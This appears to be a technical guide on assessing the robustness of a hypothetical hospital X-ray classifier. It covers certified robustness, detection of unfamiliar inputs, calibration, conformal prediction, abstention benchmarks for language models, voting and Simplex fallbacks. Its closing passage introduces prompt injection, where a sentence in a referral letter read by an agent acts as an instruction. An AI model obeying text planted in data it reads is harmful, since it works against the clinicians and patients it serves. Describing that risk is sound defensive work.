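The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the hospital has to run that version, which needs extra computation and sometimes refuses to answer. When Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies per prediction on ImageNet, their system declined to answer for 12% of images, compared with 1% when they used 10,000 copies. They also point out that an attacker can force many refusals with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. In a busy emergency department, frequent refusals could themselves cause harm.

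More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 12% at radius 3 with σ = 1. The higher noise level reduced clean accuracy from 67% to 44%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) sets the noise level separately for each image. This choice must also be certified, so the final radius is the smaller of two radii and the two failure probabilities add up. Compared with earlier methods that vary the noise, it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a relative 15.6% to 20.0% at radii from 0.5 to 1. It needs about 60% more computation per prediction than standard smoothing.

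### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is the international standard on using formal methods, meaning techniques of mathematical proof, to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers how to select, apply and manage them. Its four criteria are stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, and AESIA describes properties with the same names:

- Stability is how far the output may change when the input varies within a stated range. For a classifier, it usually means that the label stays the same.
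- Sensitivity sets a numerical limit on how much the output may vary. AESIA gives the example of an insulin pump whose dose must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits.
- Relevance is how strongly each input affects the output. A person can use it to check that an X-ray classifier responds to the lungs and not to a mark in the corner.
- Reachability concerns systems that act repeatedly on their surroundings. The question is whether a sequence of decisions can lead to a goal or to a failure.

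The certificates described above address stability, and bound propagation can also prove limits on sensitivity. Reachability hardly applies to the hypothetical X-ray classifier because it labels each image once and does not control anything.

The standard's companion overview, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), describes formal methods alongside statistical tests and field trials. It treats the three as complementary because each gives only a partial indication of robustness. A certificate is therefore only part of the evidence an assessor needs.

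### Where the guarantee stops

The distance used in the proof may not match the image changes that occur in hospitals. Brightening a whole 224-by-224 X-ray by 8 levels barely alters its appearance, but the change has a length of 7.0, six times the certified radius of 1.16. The certificate therefore does not cover a different exposure setting or a new scanner. The radius can also include changes that matter medically. A change of length 1.16 could shift 1,000 pixels by 9 levels each, which might erase the faint edge of a small collapsed lung, and the certified classifier would still give the same label.

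A certificate covers only the tested image. With smoothing, the hospital could certify each new image as it arrives, if it can run the model 100,000 times per image.

Numerical precision is a subtler problem, because many verifiers model exact arithmetic while real computers round. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input very close to a decision boundary can be a counterexample or not depending on the software that runs the network. If the X-ray provider verifies a 32-bit model and then ships an 8-bit version to save memory, the shipped version is a different function and the certificate doesn't apply to it.

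Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 contest, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including one from the winner, though many of these were invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. A tool called SobolBox can report that a property holds based on sampling alone, which its developer acknowledges is unsound.

A certificate doesn't show that the predicted label is correct, so the provider should report certified accuracy as well as the share of stable answers.

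Hu and colleagues note that a valid certificate holds against every attack within its radius, including attacks not yet invented, while a model that withstands current attacks may fail against later ones. Proofs can also cover changes other than pixel noise. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 tasks involving camera movements and all 72 involving a learned model of slanted handwriting. When a network has few inputs, a proof can cover a whole region of use. For aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, the leading tools settled all 186 tasks, proving 139 properties and refuting 47.

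The reply is weaker for medical images. The camera movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a proof about slanted digits applies to real images only to the extent that the model used to slant them is realistic. A certificate gives the X-ray provider strong evidence that its system withstands slight digital tampering, but only weak evidence about how it will perform on new equipment.

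### What the provider must record

An assessor needs enough detail to repeat the proof and see its assumptions. The entry for the invented classifier might read as follows.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The label "urgent" stays the same for every permitted change to the image |
| Norm | Largest change to any single pixel |
| Radius | 1/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Share certified | Of 2,000 urgent test images: 1,310 correct and certified, 240 with a counterexample, 150 unresolved, 300 misclassified without any change |
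| Tool | Name, exact version and settings; 1,000 seconds per image |
| Assumptions | 32-bit arithmetic on the processor used in the product; changes occur after the contrast software has run |

The certified share is 65.5%, and the unresolved images could raise the true share to at most 73%. A provider who uses smoothing should also report the noise level σ, the number of noisy copies, the failure probability per image and the share of refusals.

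## Detecting unreliable inputs and declining to decide

Certificates cover only tested images, but hospitals also send untested ones, and some will be damaged, unfamiliar or hard to read. A system can catch some of these in use and pass them to a person. AESIA expects a high-risk system to detect when its inputs or operating conditions fall outside those its purpose allows.

Suppose a hospital buys a new portable scanner and sends its first image to the hypothetical X-ray system. The image must pass four checks before the system answers automatically.

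| Check | Takes in | Computes | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range validation | The file and its header | Comparisons with fixed rules | "Accept", or the rule that failed |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | The image, or the model's internal numbers for it | A score for how unusual it is | "Accept" or "refer" |
| Confidence estimate | The model's output for each class | The chance that the answer is right | A number from 0 to 1 |
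| Abstention rule | The confidence, or a set of plausible labels | A comparison with a threshold | A label, or a referral to a radiologist |

The checks address different problems, so good results on one are not evidence about the others. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and assessors, lists intercepting model errors and estimating uncertainty as separate risk areas, alongside robustness.

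### Format and range validation

Hospitals exchange X-rays as DICOM files, which contain the pixels and a header with details of the patient, the scanner and the pixel format. The invented system could require a readable file, a header that identifies a frontal chest image, a minimum image size, and brightness values within the declared range.

Files vary more than a provider might expect. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Of the 3,000 Hanoi files, 1,033 were compressed, and the pixels had between 10 and 16 bits each. The software also had to invert any image whose format reversed black and white, because otherwise the classifier would have received a negative.

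Rules can also be too strict. Only 468 of the 3,000 Hanoi headers gave the patient's age, so a rule requiring it would have rejected 84% of the files.

Some rules can check what the image shows. Chapagai and colleagues used another network to outline the lungs and heart in the Stanford and Hanoi images. They kept an outline only if it showed a heart and two lungs side by side, with the lungs filling 10% to 70% of the image. All but one of 3,720 outlines passed. They used these rules to discard bad outlines, but a provider could use the same rules to reject an X-ray of a knee. The image from the new portable scanner would pass because it shows a normal arrangement of lungs and heart.

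### Three scores for unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection gives each input a score for how much it differs from the training data, and stops the input if the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors reuse numbers that the classifier has already computed. Its last layer produces a number z_k, the logit, for each class k. The layer before that produces a list of numbers h, the features, which summarise the image. Three common scores are:

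- **Maximum class probability**, max over k of exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). A low value is suspicious.
- **Energy**, −log Σ_j exp(z_j). A high value is suspicious.
- **Mahalanobis distance**, min over c of √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]. Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c in the training data, and the matrix Σ describes how the features vary around those averages. A large value is suspicious.

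An invented model with two features shows how the scores can disagree. Urgent images have average features (1, 0) and non-urgent images (−1, 0), and each feature varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The logits are h₁, the first feature, for "urgent" and −h₁ for "not urgent". The model does not use the second feature because it does not help separate the classes. The new scanner raises that feature to 6.

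| Score | Typical urgent image, features (1, 0) | Image from the new scanner, features (2, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 88% | 98% |
| Energy | −1.13 | −2.02 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 6.1 |

By the first two scores, the strange image looks more familiar than the typical one. A classifier learns only what separates its classes, so its confidence reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between them, even if the training data contained nothing like that image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model for cats and dogs that confidently mislabels an aeroplane because the aeroplane has some feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

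The distance score works in this example only because the network still computes the second feature, and training does little to preserve features a network does not need. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance score to detect dogs. The AUROC for telling dogs from familiar images was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had placed the dogs among the cats. They conclude that no adjustment of the formula will fix this, because having unusual features or an uncertain label is not the same as coming from an unfamiliar source.

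### Detection results on medical images

That conclusion is too pessimistic for some kinds of medical image and about right for others. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 scores on 14 datasets built around tissue slides, keyhole surgery and brain scans. It ranked the scores on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, such as slides of another type of cancer. The average AUROC was 78.6% for the Mahalanobis distance, 53.2% for the maximum probability and 48.8% for energy. The AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 63.2% on tissue slides to 96.2% on brain scans.

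In the surgery data, when the classifier labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on unfamiliar images of robotic surgery on pigs.

A version that combines distances from several layers of the network averaged 96.1. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may mislead, because the method mostly detects changes in equipment. It did much worse on slides that showed a different type of cell but came from the same scanner and institution. In the X-ray system, such a detector might catch the new scanner but miss a disease that was absent from the training data.

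A provider preparing for unknown changes can take less from these results, because the benchmark tuned the methods on samples of the unfamiliar images, which the provider would not have. The ranking also tended to reverse on ordinary photographs, where scores based on probabilities and logits did better than those based on features. A provider therefore has to test a detector on its own kind of image. For X-rays, one alternative is a separate network that learns what familiar images look like. *AdverX-Ray* (2025) does this, using images taken with different settings as the unfamiliar set.

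### Confidence and calibration

The classifier may label unfamiliar images from the new scanner correctly and still mislabel a familiar one from an old scanner. The next check therefore estimates the chance of an error.

Chapagai and colleagues tested several signals for detecting false positives, findings that the model reported but the patient did not have. The margin, the gap between the model's output and its decision threshold, was the best single signal in five of six combinations of model and site, but it separated true from false positives with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69. An earlier paper, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, also found that a simple measure, the plain class probability, was the best method overall. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) compared confidence scores on four biomedical tasks, under blur,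 noise and changes of clinic, and found none that reliably prevented silent failures.

Some providers also show a saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the answer, so a doctor can notice when the model relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector tuned at the original hospital never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011. The maps for wrong flags were usually as plausible as those for correct ones.

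A confidence value is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers:

P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c.

Of 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, about 900 should be right. To measure calibration, an engineer sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

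AESIA lists two standard corrections for a model's confidence. Platt scaling converts the model's output z into 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))), where the engineer fits a and b on held-out images. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, instead of a smooth curve. Neither gives the model new information about which images are hard. A model that reports 90% confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated if it is right 90% of the time, but that confidence doesn't help choose which images to refer.

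Calibration can fail at a new hospital even if the images look the same. Suppose the X-ray model is calibrated where 20% of images are urgent, then used at a clinic where only 5% are. If the model gives an image a 90% probability of being urgent, the odds are 9 to 1. But the prior odds drop from 0.25 to 0.053 at the clinic, so the correct odds there are about 1.9 to 1, a probability of 65%. New equipment adds further errors that this kind of calculation can't predict.

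The same problem affects decision thresholds. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, one classifier detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH, but only 0.8% (1 of 121 cases) at Stanford with the same threshold. The classifier had kept most of its ability to recognise edema, and still ranked patients with the condition above those without it fairly well (AUROC 0.83). The threshold was wrong for that hospital. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on a local sample before use.

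### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier and doesn't require calibrated probabilities. For the X-ray system, with 999 calibration images and a permitted error rate α of 5%, the common "split" version runs as follows:

1. Set aside n = 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
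2. Give each a score s = 1 − (the probability the model assigned to the correct label). A high score means that the model did badly on that image.
3. Sort the scores and compute the rank (n + 1)(1 − α) = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, rounding up if necessary. The threshold q is the 950th smallest score. Suppose that it is 0.8.
4. For a new image, compute 1 − (the probability) for every possible label, and keep each label whose score is at most q. Here that means every label with a probability of at least 20%.
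5. If the set contains exactly one label, return it. Otherwise, refer the image to a radiologist.

If an image has a 90% probability of "urgent" and a 10% probability of "not urgent", its set contains only "urgent", so the system decides. If the probabilities are 70% and 30%, the set contains both labels, so the system abstains.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α.

The 95% guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the 999 calibration images and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 950. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 999 images, the true rate usually lies within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

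A provider could easily overstate this guarantee, because it applies to all the label sets, not specifically to the cases the system decides. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images get both labels, so their sets must include the correct one. If 50 of the other 400 get the wrong single label, 95% of all sets contain the correct label, as guaranteed, but the system is wrong in 12.5% of the cases it decides.

The errors can also be concentrated in one group. If 100 of the 1,000 images are urgent and all 50 errors fall among them, half of the urgent patients get the wrong label. One remedy is for the provider to set a separate threshold for each class, using only calibration images from that class.

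### Conformal prediction under distribution shift

The image from the new portable scanner is not exchangeable with calibration images from older machines. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes such violations as "all too common". Even a change in the mix of familiar images breaks exchangeability. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct answer for 98% of images from fixed scanners and 83% from portable ones. With 80% fixed and 20% portable images, the overall rate is 95%. If the hospital moves to an even mix, the rate drops to 90.5%, although the model and the threshold have not changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this effect and its reverse, in which easier cases dominate and the sets contain the correct answer more often than necessary.

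*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) reviews several kinds of methods for data that aren't exchangeable. Weighted methods give more influence to calibration images that resemble the new ones. Others handle changes in how common each class is, prepare for the worst shift within a stated limit, or handle data that arrive over time. Each method replaces exchangeability with another assumption. Weighting, for instance, requires a good estimate of how much more common each kind of image has become, and it can't help with a kind that the calibration data lack.

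A new hospital can usually supply images long before they are labelled. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* uses unlabelled images to estimate how far coverage has fallen below the guaranteed level and to reduce the shortfall. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on the model's own predicted labels for the new images, adding some randomness where the model is uncertain. This reduced the shortfall on three datasets of small images but made the prediction sets larger. In the X-ray system, larger sets would mean more referrals.

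### Coverage and selective risk

Any abstention rule has two results that belong together:

coverage = decided cases / all cases

selective risk = wrong decisions / decided cases

"Coverage" here means the share of cases that the system decides. In conformal prediction, the word means the share of prediction sets that contain the true answer, so a provider should state which meaning it uses.

The table shows one invented classifier on 1,000 images at three confidence thresholds.

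| Confidence required | Decided | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Accuracy on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 800 | 48 | 80% | 6% | 94% |
| 95% | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% | 98% |

The reported accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, but the model is the same in every row. At the highest threshold, radiologists receive 500 images, and the model would have classified 410 of them correctly. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much time the radiologists have and what happens to an image before they review it.

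An assessor can therefore compare two systems fairly only at the same coverage, or along the whole curve of risk against coverage. AESIA recommends accuracy-rejection curves, which show the same trade-off. A curve also shows whether the confidence estimate identifies likely errors better than chance, because referring images at random would leave the selective risk at 10%.

On real X-rays, the gain can be small. At the Hanoi hospitals, 56.6% of one classifier's flags were wrong, and when Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half, 42.1% of the remaining flags were still wrong. By these figures, the discarded half contained about a third of the correct flags, so a system that dropped uncertain flags without referring them would lose many real findings.

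### Abstention by language models

A language model can abstain by writing that it does not know, or that the question lacks a necessary detail or rests on a false premise. *Twin Worlds* (2026) groups existing abstention methods into further training, estimates of uncertainty, and comparison of answers from several models.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on answerable questions and more than 35,000 unanswerable ones, such as what dose of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained on average 24% less often than their counterparts without it. The models tested are now old, and the software that judged whether an answer was an abstention matched human judgments only 88% of the time.

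Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They asked every question in two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. When the correct answer was present, individual models abstained on 0% to 63% of questions. Replacing it with a wrong answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. The differences between models therefore mostly reflect a general readiness to abstain rather than a response to whether a correct option exists.

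ChatGPT Astra shows why accuracy and abstention rates belong together. It was right in 54% of the cases where it chose an answer, the highest share of the eight, but it abstained in 69% of all cases. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained in 1% and was right in 29%. Half of the questions had no correct option, so a model that never abstained could reach 50% at most. No expert checked the questions, and some of the "wrong" options may be defensible.

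A benchmark's results also depend on how it scores refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) notes that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they penalize a wrong answer no more than a refusal. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts refusals as zero. In the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies about 12% wrong answers. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest such rate, at 4%. That rate alone would be a poor basis for choosing a model, since a model that refused every question would score 0%.

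### Recording thresholds, referrals and misses

AESIA asks providers to document the ranges of input and output data and the minimum acceptable value of each robustness metric. If the system cannot guarantee that minimum, the provider must give the deployer a way to alert a human operator or stop the system. For the checks in this section, the file should also contain every validation rule, the formula for each score, and each threshold, with the date the provider set it and the data used. If the provider adjusted a threshold after seeing the test results, those results are no longer an independent test. For conformal prediction, the file should give n, α, the threshold and the reasons for expecting new images to be exchangeable with the calibration images.

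Referral rates need a breakdown by group. The invented provider might report these results for 5,000 test images:

| Group | Images | Referred | Wrong among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanners | 4,500 | 360 (8%) | 166 of 4,140 (4.0%) |
| Portable scanners | 500 | 190 (38%) | 31 of 310 (10.0%) |
| All | 5,000 | 550 (11%) | 197 of 4,450 (4.4%) |

The system refers more than a third of the portable images and is still wrong on a tenth of those it decides, although the overall figures look reasonable. The provider should add the same breakdown for urgent and non-urgent cases, because a referral may delay an urgent patient's care.

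Measuring missed detections requires a separate test with images that the system should stop. The provider might run 400 images from scanners outside the operating range and find that the detector stops 260 and misses 140. The file should list the misses by scanner and type of problem, and state how many of the 140 then received a wrong label. It should also state whether the engineers used images from those scanners to tune the detector.

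## Redundancy, fallback and safe shutdown

Holding back a doubtful X-ray helps the patient only if someone or something else then deals with it. The radiologist who should read it may be busy, the server may have crashed, or the classifier may make an error that no check detects. Providers prepare for such failures with spare components, backups and planned ways of stopping. The EU's AI Act mentions these measures as ways to achieve robustness (European Commission, *Article 15*). The table shows how the invented X-ray system might use them.

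| Measure | In the invented X-ray system | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate components | A second server takes over when the first crashes | Wrong answers, because both servers run the same model |
| Voting | Three different models classify each image, and the majority decides | Errors that the models share |
| Simpler backup | A fixed rule moves images from the emergency department to the front of the queue | Urgent cases on other wards |
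| Reduced service | The system classifies images from fixed scanners only and refers the rest | Errors on fixed-scanner images |
| Handover to a person | A radiologist reads the image at once | Delays when many images arrive together |
| Controlled shutdown | A warning replaces the flags, and radiologists read images in order of arrival | Longer waits for urgent patients |

Duplicate servers protect availability but do not correct wrong answers. In AESIA's example, software that police stations use to assess complaints runs in several data centres so that a failure at one does not suspend the service. Comparing the outputs of identical copies can reveal a hardware fault that makes them differ, but not a mistake that comes from the model itself.

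### What voting gains

Voting among different models is an attempt to correct wrong answers. Suppose that three models label each image "urgent" or "not urgent", that each errs on 5% of images, and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two models err or all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7% of images.

If one tenth of each model's errors have a common cause, such as a batch of wrong labels that all three learned from, all three models get the same 0.5% of images wrong. On the remaining images, each model errs independently about 4.5% of the time, so the majority is wrong on another 0.59% of images. The total is about 1.1%, nearly half of it from the shared errors. If half of each model's errors are shared, the total is 2.7%. If all of them are, it is 5%, and the hospital's three models together are no more accurate than one.

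### Separately built models make the same errors

Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program, which programmers at two universities had independently written to the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

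Language models also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Some of this agreement may only mean that certain wrong options are more tempting, but shared errors make voting between models less reliable whatever their cause. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

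How much is a larger panel worth, then? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this comes to 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted less than one. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. People often disagree about such sentences too, and Kohli counted the majority of 100 annotators as correct, so some of these "errors" are defensible.

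That objection is weaker in mathematics, where an answer can be checked. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. Estimating joint failures from the correlations between pairs of models would have given less than half that number. Seventeen is a small number, but the result is a good reason for a provider to count joint failures directly instead of inferring them from pairs.

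For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both err is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out. If two X-ray models each miss 5% of urgent cases, independent errors would leave 0.25% missed by both. With ρ = 0.3 the figure is 1.7%. The second model still disagrees on about two thirds of the cases that the first one misses, so disagreement remains a useful reason to refer an image to a radiologist. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

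Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read answers from the internal activations of language models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The experiments did not use X-rays, so the provider of an X-ray system has to measure joint errors on its own images, particularly if its models were trained on the same public collections.

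### A monitor and a simpler controller

Another approach is to hand control to a simpler component when the complex one fails. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a simple verified controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's complex controller runs alongside a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the architecture for machines that use AI, because testing and verification before release cannot anticipate every situation.

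The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no controller can save it. For a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, the monitor must act while the distance to the obstacle is still at least

v(t_detect + t_switch) + v² / (2a),

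where v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration, and the two times are the delays before braking starts. Take an invented robot that moves at 3 m/s, brakes at 3 m/s², and needs 0.1 seconds to detect an obstacle and 0.05 seconds to switch. It travels 0.45 metres before it starts to brake and 1.5 metres while braking. A monitor set to react at 1.6 metres looks safe if the engineer forgets the delays, and it would let the robot hit the wall.

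*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. A laser scanner measured the distance to obstacles every 100 milliseconds. As an obstacle came closer, the monitor capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and then stopped the rover until a person allowed the network to drive again. When someone threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the monitor triggered a stop within one scan. In another run, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover completed the course.

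Nesti and colleagues also used a neural network to balance a pendulum, which leaves much less time to respond. The monitor calculated an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup could certainly recover. The backup took over at 1 and handed control back only below 0.1, so that the two controllers did not alternate rapidly. In 10,000 measurements, the network's slowest response took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds allowed, a thin margin that an average would not have shown. Strictly, the monitor should also have predicted the next state, since one bad command could carry the pendulum past recovery before the next check. The researchers left this prediction out to save computing time. They never saw such a failure, which is reassuring but does not prove that it cannot happen.

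The best evidence from real emergencies comes from the F-16 fighter, whose Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts as a fallback for the pilot. The system has a single recovery manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take in that manoeuvre, and flies it if the path would meet the terrain plus a safety buffer. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, credits the system with saving 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12.

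Acting too early is also a problem. After flight tests with pilots, the engineers decided that a recovery was acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

The design transfers only partly to the X-ray system. Altitude and distance are easy to measure, but no simple verified program can detect an individual error by the classifier, such as a missed collapsed lung. A monitor could still detect that the classifier has stopped responding, or has flagged nothing for an hour, and switch to having X-rays read in order of arrival.

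### When the fallback fails too

A monitor can miss an error that also affects the component it checks. In Nesti and colleagues' rover, the network and the monitor both used distances from the same scanner, processed by the same software, so an error in those distances could have made both wrong. Auto GCAS has a related weakness, because faulty navigation data could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore checks the subsystems it depends on and does not act if one of them has failed.

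A fallback may never run during ordinary operation. The rover's network could not command more than 1 m/s, so the speed caps had no effect in a normal run, and Nesti and colleagues had to drive the rover at nearly 3 m/s to test them. In the invented X-ray system, the backup rule reads the department name from each file. If a software update at the hospital renamed that field, the fault could go unnoticed for a year, until the classifier failed and the rule could not recognise any emergency images.

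Handover to a person fails if the person has too little time or cannot respond. In the F-16, the unconscious pilot could not respond to recorded warnings or the instructor's radio calls. AESIA expects a system to shut down automatically if nobody answers its alerts within a time established as safe. The provider can calculate that time by working back from the deadline for the task. For example, a radiologist might have to read an urgent X-ray within 15 minutes of its arrival. If the system needs up to 5 minutes to detect its own failure and reading takes 2, the alert can go unanswered for at most 8 minutes.

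The people who support an automated system are also a shared dependency. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis encountered thousands of dark traffic signals. The cars treat these as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the blackout caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed responses and added to congestion. In a hypothetical case where staff can answer 20 requests a minute and demand rises from 10 to 40, 200 requests are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car waits ten minutes for an answer. Staffing planned for isolated failures is therefore inadequate when one event affects every car.

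Stopped taxis were themselves a hazard that weekend, and some blocked others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and later began a fleet-wide software update, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

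A provider therefore has to define a safe state for each situation. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circling path for it, and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. For a car, where it stops matters as much as whether it stops. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, SAE's *ADS* (2026), an engineering association's proposal on the draft rules, noted that the draft did not require a report when a car stopped in an unsafe location. An assessor may need to ask for those cases separately.

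Stopping the X-ray system harms nobody directly, but stopping it without notice could cause harm, because radiologists who see no flag may assume that the classifier has classed the image as not urgent. The invented system therefore shows a warning in place of the flags when it stops.

### What the provider must record

For every fallback, the file should contain:

- the trigger, its threshold, and the condition for returning to normal operation;
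- the slowest measured times for detection, switching and human response, next to the time available before harm occurs;
- the safe state, how long the system can remain in it, and situations in which it is unsafe;
- everything that the main component and its fallback share, including training data, sensors, software, power, network links and staff;
- for voting, the number of test cases on which two or more models were wrong together;
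- the date and result of each fault-injection drill, in which engineers cause a failure on purpose.

The invented provider might report these drills, with 20 trials of each:

| Injected fault | Required response | Successes | Slowest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First server loses power | Second server takes over within 60 seconds | 20 of 20 | 41 seconds |
| Classifier stops responding | Warning and arrival order within 30 seconds | 20 of 20 | 12 seconds |
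| Classifier labels every image "not urgent" | Warning and arrival order within 10 minutes | 13 of 20 | 9 minutes |
| Hospital's network link fails | Second server takes over within 60 seconds | 0 of 20 | None |

The system handles crashes well but does much worse when a classifier keeps running and gives wrong answers. The last row shows that both servers depended on the same link. Even the perfect scores are limited evidence, because a fallback that fails 13% of the time would still pass all 20 independent trials about one time in 16.

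## Protecting language models and agents from manipulation

The drills above simulate unintended faults. A system that contains a language model (a model that generates text) also has to withstand people who write text to change what the system does.

Suppose the invented X-ray provider adds an assistant built on a language model. The assistant summarises each image's referral letter for the radiologist, and can move a patient in the reading queue or email the referring doctor. Because it can use tools as well as write, it is an agent. The model receives the provider's instructions, the radiologist's question and the letter as one sequence of text. Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data, but nothing inside a language model enforces that separation, so a sentence in the letter can work as an instruction.

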